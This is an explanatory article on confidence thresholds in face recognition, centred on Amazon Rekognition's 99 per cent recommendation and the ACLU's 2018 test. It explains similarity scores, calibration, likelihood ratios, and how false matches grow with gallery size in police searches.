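# Confidence score thresholds as safeguards in high-stakes decisions

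## Score thresholds and the dispute over Amazon's 99 per cent setting

A confidence score threshold is the lowest score at which an automated system reports a result. Many systems that classify or recognise things give each output a score. A hospital program, for instance, scores a patient's risk of becoming gravely ill, and a face recognition program scores how alike two photographs are. Somebody then chooses the threshold. Raising it generally brings fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

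Companies that sell such systems often respond to worries about error by recommending a high threshold. The best-known example is Amazon's recommendation that police use a 99 per cent threshold when they search for faces with Rekognition, an image-analysis service offered by its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon publicly stressed that figure in July 2018, after a civil liberties group ran a test in which Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with other people's arrest photographs.

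### How a face search works

Police investigations mostly use one-to-many search. The software compares an image of an unknown person (the probe), perhaps a still from a shop camera, with every image in a database of known people (the gallery), such as past arrestees. In live camera systems, the gallery is usually called a watchlist. Unlocking a phone, by contrast, involves checking one face against one claimed identity.

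AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, a "service card" that covers the product as of October 2024, describes four steps in matching. The software finds the face in the image, cuts out the head and turns it upright, converts the cropped picture into a face vector, and compares that vector with another to produce a similarity score between 0 and 100. A face vector is a list of numbers that represents the face, and engineers elsewhere often call it a template. In a search, the software compares the probe image's vector with every vector stored in the gallery, which each customer has to build because Amazon doesn't supply one.

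No system gives a high score to every pair of pictures of the same person and a low score to every pair of pictures of different people across all lighting, poses, cameras and expressions. AWS gives the example of two people who differ only in the shape of their eyes and may look the same in identical sunglasses, while one person can look very different from one photograph to the next. Some pairs of strangers therefore score higher than some pairs of pictures of one person, so any threshold the customer sets can produce false matches or missed matches.

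Vendors often call the similarity score "confidence" and write it with a percentage sign. AWS's technical reference for *SearchFacesByImage*, Rekognition's search command, uses both words for the same number. The customer, not the software, decides whether two faces belong to one person, by setting a threshold, having someone look at the pictures, or both.

Rekognition's search command has settings for the minimum score and the maximum number of faces to return, which can be anything from 1 to 4,096. It returns the faces as a candidate list, highest score first. Suppose the five gallery images most like a certain probe score 91, 86, 82, 74 and 69. With a threshold of 99, the list is empty. With 85 it has two faces, and with 80 it has three. An agency that sets the minimum to 0 and asks for five faces gets all five, and it would get five candidates for almost any other face it submitted.

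This makes a large difference to people in the gallery, because the person in the probe is often not among them (a "non-mated" search). A search with a threshold can then correctly return nobody, but if the system always returns the top candidates, every name on the list is wrong and only the reviewer's judgement can keep those people from being investigated. *About-Face*, by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes both arrangements and a third in which the system presents only the single closest match, usually with a minimum score. POGO expects this third form mostly in live systems that scan passers-by. *About-Face* also compares these searches to police line-ups, where good practice requires the officer to tell the witness that the suspect may not be present, because the witness may otherwise feel obliged to pick whoever looks most similar.

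One argument for listing matches without a minimum score is that a blurred or badly lit picture of the right person may score low, and a high threshold would hide that person from an investigator who might have recognised the face. An Amazon spokesman made roughly this argument on behalf of a sheriff's office in Oregon, praising its willingness to accept lower scores in exchange for more leads. But an agency that works this way no longer uses the threshold as a safeguard, and a vendor's advice about the minimum score has no effect on what its officers see.

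### The ACLU's test of July 2018

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was already campaigning against police use of Rekognition when it ran its test, which cost $12.33. Its staff built a gallery of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it with public photos of all 535 sitting members of the House and Senate, leaving the threshold at Amazon's default of 80 per cent. The ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that the software matched 28 of the members to somebody else's arrest photo.

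The ACLU counted every match as false, so it treated every search as non-mated, and all 535 should have returned no match. About one member in 19 was matched, although this is only about two false matches per million face comparisons. The test fairly measured what a customer gets by opening an ordinary account and leaving the settings unchanged. Anyone could repeat it cheaply, and the ACLU did not need Amazon's cooperation to run it.

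The test could not show much beyond that. The ACLU tried only one threshold, and its published account names the 28 members but gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how many of the matches would have remained at 95 or 99 per cent. None of the people searched for were in the gallery, so the test did not measure how often Rekognition finds the right person when they are there. No officer reviewed the results, so the test ended before the stage at which a false match would start to affect anyone.

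The ACLU also concluded that the errors fell disproportionately on people of colour, who made up 20 per cent of Congress but nearly 40 per cent of the false matches. That is 11 people, where an even spread would have given five or six. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only once or twice in a hundred such tests. The make-up of the gallery may explain part of the gap. If a large share of the arrest photos showed Black and Latino people, Black and Latino members of Congress had more potential lookalikes. The ACLU's account does not give the gallery's composition, so the result is a good reason to test for unequal error rates but does not reliably show how large the difference is.

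### Amazon's replies

Amazon first responded in a press statement, quoted in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*. The company said an 80 per cent threshold was acceptable for photos of hot dogs, chairs and animals but unsuitable for identifying individuals, and that it guided police to use at least 95 per cent. Almost immediately, the recommendation rose to at least 99 per cent. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (Wood, 2018), Matt Wood, then general manager of artificial intelligence at AWS, gave police customers the new figure and told them to treat a match as only one input among others. POGO dates the two recommendations to the same day, BuzzFeed News dates them a day apart, and Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) included both in one article.

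Wood presented 99 per cent as established advice. The CCTV User Group quotes the post as saying that Amazon already recommended it in its documentation. Amazon's blog had given a different number the year before. Chris Adzima, an information systems analyst at the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, wrote a guest post there about searching arrest photos with Rekognition. The ACLU (2018) dated the post to 15 June 2017 in a public records request. Biometric Update's *Washington County Sheriff’s Office using Amazon facial recognition to ID suspects* reports that the office had loaded 300,000 such photos into the system. Adzima's post appears to be the one in which POGO found an example threshold of 85 per cent. A police department that followed Amazon's publications from 2017 to 2018 would therefore have seen thresholds of 85, 95 and 99 per cent in turn for much the same task.

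Amazon's main evidence for the 99 per cent threshold was its own test at that setting. The test again used portraits of the 535 members of Congress, but compared them with a gallery of 850,000 faces, more than thirty times the size of the ACLU's. Rekognition misidentified nobody. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reported the result along with Wood's further complaint that the ACLU's choice of arrest photos might have skewed its findings. The trade publication pointed out that this complaint also counted against Amazon, which gave no assurance that its customers would avoid the same mistake.

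Amazon's result is stronger because its gallery was larger. Each search had far more chances to produce a false match than in the ACLU's test, and none did. The higher threshold very likely helped. But Amazon changed the gallery and the threshold together, and a cleaner experiment would have searched the ACLU's 25,000 photos again at 80, 95 and 99 per cent. Zero errors in 535 searches is also consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with a true rate of up to about one false alert in every 180 searches, which would matter to a department that runs thousands.

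A more serious gap is that Amazon, like the ACLU, reported no mated searches, which are searches for people who are in the gallery. Software that never returned a match would also have produced zero false matches. Without knowing how many correct matches the 99 per cent setting discards, nobody can judge whether investigators would accept it, and they are likely to lower a setting they find useless. The probes were also portraits, which are much easier to match than security camera frames.

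The two tests are consistent, since Rekognition made a noticeable number of false matches at its default threshold and few or none at 99 per cent on good photographs. The disagreement was about which setting police would use and who was responsible for it. Wood thought it reasonable for governments to specify the threshold that police must meet. By POGO's account, Amazon then publicly defended the Oregon sheriff's office for searching with no minimum threshold. ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition* reported that, some months after Wood's statement, AWS's vice-president for public policy, Michael Punke, proposed rules that would require both human review and a 99 per cent threshold in law enforcement.

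### What Amazon recommends now

The 99 per cent figure still appears in AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, an undated page for the general public. Customers who set up a search will also see other figures, including those in a second technical reference, AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*, and in AWS's sample code.

| Where the number appears | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
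| AWS public facts page | 99 | Police and public safety; also staff badge checks with no human review |
| AWS public facts page | 80 | Personal photo collections |
| AWS service card | 95 | Example for verifying identity |
| AWS service card | 80 | Example for finding known people in photos and video |
| AWS search command | 80 | Default; the customer may enter anything from 0 to 100 |
| AWS face search settings | 80 | Default; the software raises any lower value to 80 |
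| AWS sample code | 70 | Demonstration of a face search |

Some of this variety is sensible. A wrong face in a holiday album does little harm, and AWS tells customers to weigh the harm of a false match against that of a missed one. But the default is still the 80 per cent that Wood called wrong for public safety in 2018. The 99 per cent figure is advice on a web page, which someone at the agency has to find and enter. Amazon already enforces a minimum in its face search settings, where a customer who enters 60 gets 80. It could presumably do the same at 99 for police accounts.

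AWS has also become more careful in its claims about the similarity score. Its public page says that even a 99 per cent similarity does not guarantee a match, and that police should use the software only to narrow the field for human analysis. In its service card, AWS leaves the choice of threshold to the customer and describes how to make it. The customer should collect image pairs that represent the intended use, label each pair as the same person or different people, and try higher and lower thresholds until the results are satisfactory. AWS asks for human review where a decision affects someone's rights. It also warns that larger galleries are more likely to contain two people who look alike, and recommends periodic retesting because a change in the images or the service can change the scores.

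The card reports one outside test, in which iBeta, an accredited laboratory, ran Rekognition at a threshold of 95 on sharp, well-lit identity photos divided into six groups by skin tone and gender. In the worst-performing group for each measure, the software correctly rejected 99.99988 per cent of pairs showing different people, wrongly accepting about one in a million, and recognised 99.97 per cent of pairs showing the same person. These are very good figures for checking a customer's selfie against a passport, but they don't measure how the same threshold performs when police use a dim picture taken from above. AWS itself says that error rates will differ between two customers whose cameras differ.

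### Where the police moratorium stands

The 99 per cent advice is currently theoretical for many police departments, because Amazon does not allow them to use face comparison in connection with criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The company announced a one-year moratorium on police use in June 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, and extended it indefinitely in May 2021. The moratorium was still in the AWS service terms in May 2026.

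The wording is narrower than the announcement suggested. For *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, Computer Weekly checked archived copies of the terms and found that the phrase about criminal investigations first appeared in a copy from 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement. The magazine investigated because the US Department of Justice had disclosed in January 2024 that the FBI was using Rekognition. Amazon replied that the service has many functions unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach. Its reply did not settle the magazine's question of whether the moratorium applies to federal agencies, and the FBI declined to say which functions it could use.

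The terms suggest that some law enforcement use remains possible. They define a law enforcement agency broadly, as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, and set conditions for such agencies when they compare faces in criminal investigations. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone takes action that could affect a person's civil liberties. The agency must train its staff and publish a description of how it uses face recognition. It may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without independent review, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious harm. None of these clauses sets a minimum score, so an agency could search at 80 per cent, against Amazon's advice, without breaching them.

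The moratorium also does not stop a police force from buying face recognition from another company. The ACLU had wanted Congress to halt police use of the technology from any vendor. Lawmakers were still pursuing a version of that idea in September 2026, when they reintroduced a bill that would require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

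Unless a law of that kind passes, much depends on the settings that vendors recommend and agencies choose. Amazon cited an encouraging test on portraits for its 99 per cent setting, but the default was 80 per cent and there was no means of making police adopt the higher one. For a recommended threshold to protect the person whose photograph comes up in a search, the agency must at least be using it, and somebody must know how often photographs of different people reach that score in a gallery of that size, with pictures of that quality.

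## Establish what the score measures

A face similarity score measures how close two lists of numbers are, one for each photograph, on a scale that the developer chose. It is not the probability that the photographs show the same person, though anyone who sees "99%" beside them is likely to read it that way. To turn the score into a probability, one has to know how often two photographs of one person get such a score, how often photographs of two different people do, and how likely a match was before the comparison, which no program can work out from the two faces.

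### From face vectors to a score out of 100

Systems differ in how many numbers they use for the face vector, also called an embedding. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023) tested the popular systems FaceNet, which uses 128 numbers, and ArcFace, which uses 512. Each vector is like an arrow. Developers train the software so that arrows for photographs of the same person point in nearly the same direction, while those for different people point in different directions.

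Norman and colleagues compared faces by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To calculate it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

With only two numbers per face, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, so their similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Similarity always falls between −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, and 1, for vectors that point the same way.

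The developer can then convert this figure to any scale. One developer might add 1 and multiply by 50, which turns 0.96 into 98. Another might count negative values as zero and multiply by 100, which gives 96. A third could stretch the top of the scale so that nearly every pair of photographs of the same person scores above 99. All three methods would rank the best candidates in a search in the same order but give them different scores.

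Two different people can score surprisingly high on such a scale. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) tested eight recognition systems on computer-generated faces. Among about 1,000 imaginary people, pairs of different people with the same ancestry and gender had an average cosine similarity of 0.15 or 0.33, depending on which program generated the faces. On the first scale above, those averages become 57.5 and 66.5.

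Commercial scales vary even more. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the US National Academies, lists products that score from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100, from 0 to 19,000, from 2 to 3 and from 0.6 to 0.9. Some developers' products score nearly all pairs near one end of the scale or the other, while others produce scores spread out in a bell shape. No standard governs the scales or how scores are distributed along them, and developers generally keep their comparison methods secret. The National Academies conclude that the scores cannot be interpreted as probabilities or as a "percentage match".

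Each version of the software also has its own scale. *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) describes scores as intrinsic to each version of an algorithm. A police policy that requires "99 per cent" therefore sets no particular standard unless it names the product and version. Amazon's figure applies to Rekognition, and a force that applied it to another vendor's software might end up with a much stricter or looser rule.

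An investigator cannot clear a suspect because of a low face recognition score, since a poor picture of the right person may also produce a low score. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs large public tests of face recognition, warns in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) that developers do not build the software to rule people out.

### What calibration means

Some systems produce a score that their developers intend as a probability. Such a score is judged by its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a program is well calibrated, 90 per cent of the pairs of images it scores at 90 per cent show the same person.

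To check a program's calibration, a tester runs it on pairs already known to match or not match, then groups the pairs by stated probability, for example 0 to 10 per cent, 10 to 20 per cent and so on. A reliability diagram plots the share of pairs in each group that match against the group's average stated probability. The points fall on the diagonal if the program is perfectly calibrated and below it if the program overstates the chance of a match.

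Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. The tester takes the absolute gap between stated and observed frequency in each group, then averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the program gives 600 pairs an average score of 95 per cent, and 90 per cent of them match. It gives another 400 pairs a score of 70 per cent, and 70 per cent of those match. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0, or 3 percentage points.

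A small average calibration error can hide scores that are far too high in the top group. If that group contains only a few pairs, they barely affect the average, although police are most likely to act on them. A program can also be well calibrated but useless for telling matches from non-matches. If half of all pairs match, a program that scores every pair at 50 per cent has no calibration error.

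How often a score is right also depends on the mix of pairs being compared. A developer might test a program on equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs and find that pairs scored "99 per cent" are matches 99 times in 100. That group contains 99 matches for every pair of strangers. If the program were then used on a collection with 1,000 pairs of strangers for every true match, the group would contain 1,000 pairs of strangers for every 99 matches. Only about 9 per cent of the group would be correct, even with the same software and picture quality.

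### Likelihood ratios and prior odds

Forensic scientists avoid this problem by keeping the strength of the comparison apart from what people knew beforehand. They express the strength as a likelihood ratio (LR), which for a face score is

LR = density of the score among same-person pairs ÷ density of the score among different-person pairs

The density at a given score is the height, at that score, of a smoothed graph of how often each score occurs. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 same-person pairs score within half a point of 99, compared with 2 in every million different-person pairs. Dividing 0.02 by 0.000002 gives a likelihood ratio of 10,000, so the score is 10,000 times as probable if the photographs show one person as if they show two. A ratio of 1 would favour neither explanation, and a ratio below 1 would favour different people.

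This ratio applies to one particular score, whereas a false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold. In iBeta's test of Rekognition, the figures for the worst-performing groups give a ratio of more than 800,000 for scores of 95 or higher. The ratio for a score of exactly 95 may be far smaller, because hardly any of the same-person pairs scored that low.

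Bayes' rule combines the likelihood ratio with earlier knowledge. Its simplest form uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds describe the position before the comparison and the posterior odds the position after it. To convert odds to a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. The same likelihood ratio of 10,000 leads to very different conclusions:

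| Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 100 | about 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 1 | 50 per cent |
| 1 to 100 | 100 to 1 | about 99 per cent |

The first row might describe an investigator who knows only that the person in the picture is one of about a million people in a city. The last row might describe a theft from a locked building to which about a hundred people had keys. The two photographs and their score could be identical in both cases. A vendor cannot print the right probability next to the score, because the vendor doesn't know how many people could be the person in the picture.

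The usual division of labour in court follows from this. *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (Neumann and Ausdemore, 2019) explains that proponents of this approach want forensic scientists to report only the strength of the evidence and leave the rest of the reasoning to judges and jurors, because the scientists lack the information to set prior odds. That protects a suspect only if the judge or juror takes the prior odds into account. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 is easy to misread as odds of 10,000 to 1 that the suspect is the person in the picture.

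### How forensic scientists convert scores

Converting a score to a likelihood ratio starts with a large collection of pairs, each known to come from the same source or from different sources. Morrison (2016), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, describes the basic method, which is to score many pairs of each kind and fit one curve to the same-source scores and another to the different-source scores. The likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the score from the case.

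Many laboratories use logistic regression instead, which estimates the ratio directly. It assumes that the logarithm of the ratio rises in a straight line with the score. A fitted line might be

log₁₀ LR = 0.5 × (score − 91)

On this invented line, a score of 91 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, which supports neither side, while 95 gives 100 and 99 gives 10,000. Four more points on the vendor's scale would therefore multiply the strength of the evidence by 100, which nobody could guess from the scores alone. Another method, the Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm, doesn't assume a straight line and requires only that a higher score never receive a lower ratio.

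Both methods become unreliable at the extremes, where there are few known pairs. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, therefore used logistic regression with upper and lower limits on the ratios. The study also fitted each conversion on one set of people and tested it on others, because a conversion tested on its own training data looks better than it is.

The usual measure of success is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

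Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs)

Each pair adds a penalty that grows with the strength of a misleading ratio. If two photographs show different people, a ratio of 2 adds about 1.6 and a ratio of 100 adds about 6.7, while a ratio of 1/100, which strongly supports the correct answer, adds about 0.01. A perfect system would score 0. A system that always produced a ratio of 1, giving the court no information, would score 1, and a system that scores above 1 is worse than having no evidence. Testers can split the overall penalty into two parts, one for failing to separate matches from non-matches and one for poor calibration.

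Results between 0 and 1 are harder to judge. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 136 publications on automated systems, of which 80 reported the measure. The values for face comparison ranged from 0.12 to 1.662, so at least one system did worse on its test data than a system that provides no information. The review found no clear pattern, largely because the studies used very different data, and called for shared test sets.

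Geradts's results show that performance depends on the type of picture. A commercial system in forensic use had a Cllr of 0.115 on high-quality scenes, 0.127 on simulated security camera stills and 0.347 on simulated video. These results are probably slightly better than they would be with real people, because the artificial people did not age and changed expression less.

Other kinds of evidence need the same conversion. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) examines software that tests whether two texts have the same author. It finds that no current method gives a well-calibrated ratio without a separate calibration step. For voices, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recommends testing calibration and the ability to tell speakers apart, using recordings that reflect the language, length, speaking style and sound quality of real cases.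 It allows a verbal scale where the data cannot support a number, provided the examiner explains the reasoning and uncertainty.

Verbal scales can also overstate the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* describes a pair of face images for which most human examiners chose the phrase "strong support" for the view that both showed the same person. The calculated likelihood ratio was about 27, but a European scale ties that phrase to ratios between 10,000 and 1,000,000. With prior odds of 1 to 100, a ratio of 27 gives a probability of about 21 per cent that the images show the same person, while a ratio of 10,000 gives 99 per cent.

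### The dispute over the reference population

The denominator of the likelihood ratio depends on who the "different people" are. They might be everybody in the country, or only people of the same sex, age and ancestry as the person in the picture. Forensic scientists have argued over this choice for years, most sharply in voice comparison.

Suppose an anonymous caller and a suspect share a regional accent that one in 20 people in the city have. In 2015 Hicks and others proposed that examiners should not use the unknown speaker's accent to narrow the population, arguing that the accent is itself part of the evidence. Morrison, Enzinger and Zhang replied in *Refining the relevant population in forensic voice comparison* that the proposal showed a lack of understanding of how voice comparison works in reality. The exchange continued in *Reply to Morrison et al. (2016)* (Hicks, Biedermann and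 colleagues, 2017) and *Reply to Hicks et al 2017* (Morrison, Enzinger and Zhang, 2017).

In principle, either choice of population can give the same answer. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 50 when the comparison is with other speakers who have the accent. Against the whole city it is 1,000, because the shared accent now counts as evidence and multiplies the ratio by 20. If the city has a million people, the prior odds are about 1 to 1,000,000 for the whole city and 1 to 50,000 among those with the accent. Either way, the posterior odds are 1 to 1,000. But multiplying the ratio of 1,000 by odds of 1 to 50,000 counts the accent twice and makes the case against the suspect look twenty times stronger than it is. An examiner must therefore tell the court which population the ratio assumes. The same applies to face comparisons when the picture plainly shows, for example, a woman of about sixty.

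The choice also affects calibration. Geradts fitted one conversion to all ancestry groups together and compared it with separate conversions for each group. On security camera stills and video, the single conversion overstated the evidence against people in the worst-affected groups, mainly those with South and Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces, by a factor of about two on average. It understated the evidence when the faces were European, and the extreme groups differed by a factor of more than five. On passport photos the groups hardly differed. In two collections of real photographs, Indian faces also fared worse than white ones. The extreme groups differed by a factor of roughly 6 to 15 in one collection and about 2 in the other, which had cleaner images.

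The overall Cllr showed none of this, because it averaged errors in opposite directions together. Geradts considers separate conversions for each group impractical, because the examiner would have to know and verify the suspect's group. Separate conversions also did not improve the overall Cllr in the study. Geradts instead recommends reporting the results for each group and type of image.

Neumann and Ausdemore object to score-based ratios on more fundamental grounds. A similarity score measures how alike two samples are but not how rare their shared features are. In their example, a bloodstain matches a suspect's blood type. The match is much stronger evidence if the type is AB negative, which fewer than 1 per cent of people have, than if it is O positive, which about 40 per cent have. A method that checks only whether the types agree gives both matches the same weight. Similarly, two pairs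 of faces may both score 95 even though one pair shows an ordinary face with many lookalikes. In Neumann and Ausdemore's simulations, ratios from a general population of scores tended to overstate the evidence, which is most harmful when the suspect is innocent.

They also found no easy fix. An examiner can build the different-person curve around the suspect, by comparing many strangers' samples with the suspect's own. But when there are two suspects, the result can favour either one, depending on which the examiner starts with.

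*Common or specific source, features or scores* (Boonstra, Meester and Slooten, 2024) rejects the conclusion that scores should not be used. It accepts that a score contains less information than the full measurements, but proves that a decision-maker who updates correctly on the score will, on average, do no worse than one who ignores it. The proof is sound, but a result that holds on average may not protect a suspect with an ordinary face, and the paper notes that extra information can make the decision worse in a particular case. The proof also assumes correct probabilities, which a laboratory has to estimate from data.

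Morrison ran simulations on an artificial population that he had specified, so the true likelihood ratios were known. Scores that measured only similarity performed poorly, while some that also accounted for how typical a sample was came reasonably close to the truth. Geradts tried an adjustment of this general kind, which rescales each score according to how strongly the same probe resembles a fixed set of 600 other faces. It reduced the differences between ancestry groups but did not remove them. In a set of real surveillance images, a stricter version that used only the 100 closest faces gave 4 to 7 per cent of different-person pairs a likelihood ratio above 1, so an adjustment needs testing before anyone relies on it.

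Scientists could also model the measurements themselves, which would keep the information about rarity. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, did this for glass fragments and cut the Cllr to less than a quarter of what earlier models of the same type achieved. An existing state-of-the-art system still did better by a factor of 1.5. Face vectors are likely to be harder to model, because they have hundreds of entries and glass needs only 18 chemical measurements. For now, agencies that use face recognition will mostly work with scores.

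### What to ask the provider for

An agency that deploys face recognition needs the figures behind the scale, even if it doesn't settle these disputes. It should first ask which version of the software it will receive and whether an update can change the scores. Versions can differ greatly. In NIST's 2018 tests, one developer's June software missed 20 per cent of the people it should have found, while its October software missed 5.8 per cent. Both were set so that one in a thousand searches for somebody not in the gallery returned a false match.

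The provider should also supply the full distribution of scores for same-person pairs and for different-person pairs, preferably broken down by type of image and by demographic group. Averages are not enough, because the threshold lies where the two distributions overlap. With the distributions, an analyst can estimate the likelihood ratio at a score of 95 or 99. If the provider describes its score as a probability, the agency should ask for a reliability diagram and for the proportion of true matches in the test used to produce it.

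The agency then needs to know how many people the data behind these distributions covered, what cameras took the pictures, and whether the developer had used the same people in training. It should ask how the tester chose the different-person pairs. Random pairs include many that no one would confuse, such as a young man and an old woman, so they produce fewer false matches than pairs of the same sex, age and ancestry. It should also ask how many images the software rejected before comparing them. At its default setting, the commercial system in Geradts's study failed to find a face in 22 per cent of the images, mostly small faces from security cameras. Changing that setting reduced the figure to 3.3 per cent. A test that leaves out such images is easier than the task police have.

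The provider should give the false match rate at every threshold the agency might choose, the share of same-person pairs each threshold would miss, and the number of comparisons behind each rate. A test with no false matches in 3 million independent comparisons supports a claimed false match rate of about one in a million, and a smaller test can't support a rate that low. The false match rate applies to a single comparison, so the number of false matches in a search also depends on how many faces are in the gallery.

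## Count the false matches a search will produce

To estimate how many false matches a search will return, an agency needs the false match rate at its threshold and the number of faces in its gallery. To estimate what share of its matches will be right, it also needs to know how often the people it searches for are in the gallery.

### From one comparison to a whole search

Call the false match rate f and the number of gallery faces N. If the person in the probe is not in the gallery, each comparison has a chance of 1 − f of correctly staying below the threshold. The search returns nobody only if all N comparisons stay below it. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is 1 − f multiplied by itself N times. The false positive identification rate, which is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one person, is whatever remains:

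false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When the chance of at least one false match is small, it is close to N × f. With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of 10,000, both N × f and the full formula give about 1 per cent. With a gallery of a million, N × f gives 100 per cent and the full formula gives 63 per cent. N × f is still useful there because it is the average number of false matches per search. An average of one means that some searches return two or three strangers and others return none.

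NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out this formula and warns that it doesn't fit every product. Most search algorithms compute a separate score for each gallery face, sort the scores and return those above the threshold, so their false positives grow in proportion to the gallery's size. The best-scoring stranger tends to score higher in a bigger gallery because there are more strangers to choose from, and a significant minority of algorithms adjust the scores to cancel that effect. Their false positive identification rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. NIST links to an example of each kind, apparently algorithms from SenseTime and NEC respectively. For the second kind, an agency can learn the rate only by running real one-to-many searches.

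The formula also treats f as a single number, although strangers of the same sex, age and ancestry falsely match each other more often than other strangers do. NIST's fuller version multiplies the size of each group in the gallery by the rate at which someone like the person in the probe falsely matches that group, then adds up the results. Suppose a young man's picture falsely matches other young men five times in a million and everybody else once in ten million. A gallery of 100,000 faces that includes 10,000 young men would produce an average of 0.06 false matches per search. If 60,000 of the 100,000 faces belonged to young men, the average would be 0.3.

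### The ACLU's figures in larger galleries

At a threshold of 80, the ACLU's test of Rekognition produced 28 false matches in about 13.4 million comparisons, or 2.1 per million. The table applies that rate to other galleries, including the UK's Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

| Gallery | Faces | Average false matches per non-mated search | Chance of at least one |
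|---|---|---|---|
| The ACLU's test | 25,000 | 0.05 | 5 per cent |
| Sheriff's office, Washington County | 300,000 | 0.6 | 47 per cent |
| Amazon's own test | 850,000 | 1.8 | 83 per cent |
| UK Police National Database | 16.5 million | 35 | almost 100 per cent |
| A slightly larger national gallery | 19 million | 40 | almost 100 per cent |

A false match rate that looks negligible per comparison would therefore produce about 40 wrong names in every search of 19 million photos for someone who isn't in the database. If the person is in the database, their name would appear alongside a similar number of wrong ones.

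This is a naive calculation. It uses results from the 2018 version of Rekognition at the default threshold, with clear portraits as the search photos, and counts one false match for each of the 28 members. It assumes that the software scores every gallery face separately and that the larger gallery has the same mix of people and pictures as the ACLU's. Because 28 is a small number of errors, chance alone could plausibly have made it anything from 19 to 40, which would put the average for 19 million photos between about 26 and 58.

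By the same arithmetic, if the ACLU's rate of false matches per comparison had held in Amazon's gallery of 850,000, about 445 of the 535 members of Congress would have been falsely matched. Amazon found no false matches at a threshold of 99 per cent. Differences between the two sets of arrest photos are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the higher threshold probably accounts for most of it.

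Even so, Amazon's result was consistent with a true rate of about one false alert per 180 searches, and a gallery of 19 million is 22 times as large as Amazon's. If false matches grow in proportion to gallery size, about 12 per cent of searches for people who are not in the gallery could still return a false match at the recommended threshold.

Software has improved much since the ACLU's test and was already improving fast at the time. In NIST's 2018 tests, with a gallery of 12 million people, the two best algorithms left the right person out of the top 50 candidates in fewer than 0.1 per cent of searches. Error rates had fallen to about a hundredth of their 2010 level. But for at least 5 per cent of images, the right person often came first with a score so low that a stranger could have received it. A threshold high enough to exclude strangers would also have rejected those correct matches.

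By August 2026 the accuracy gaps between developers were narrowing, and vendors were competing on how well their software handled larger galleries and side-view photographs (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). The French company Idemia announced that it ranked first in most scenarios that month (SecurityWorldMarket, 2026, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*). In September a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose sharply on the leaderboard (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*).

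The 2018 error rates are therefore best treated as an upper limit for today's leading products. They may still be about right, or too low, for a version that a police department bought years ago and never replaced. Customers also cannot work out f from a vendor's rank.

### How likely a reported match is to be right

An investigator who receives a match wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of reported matches that are correct. It depends on the base rate, which here is the chance that the person in the probe is in the gallery, before anyone runs the search. Call that chance p. Correct matches come from mated searches and false ones from non-mated searches, so if the system reports only its closest match,

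positive predictive value = (p × T) ÷ (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

where T is the true positive identification rate and F the false positive identification rate. Suppose T is 90 per cent and F is 5 per cent, and an agency runs 1,000 searches:

| Chance that the person is in the gallery | Correct matches | False matches | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 270 | 35 | 89 per cent |
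| 3 per cent | 27 | about 49 | 36 per cent |
| 0.3 per cent | about 3 | about 50 | 5 per cent |

All three rows use the same software, threshold and gallery. A detective's search of arrest photos might fit the first row if the suspect is a shoplifter known to operate in one town, and the third if the suspect is a pickpocket at an airport.

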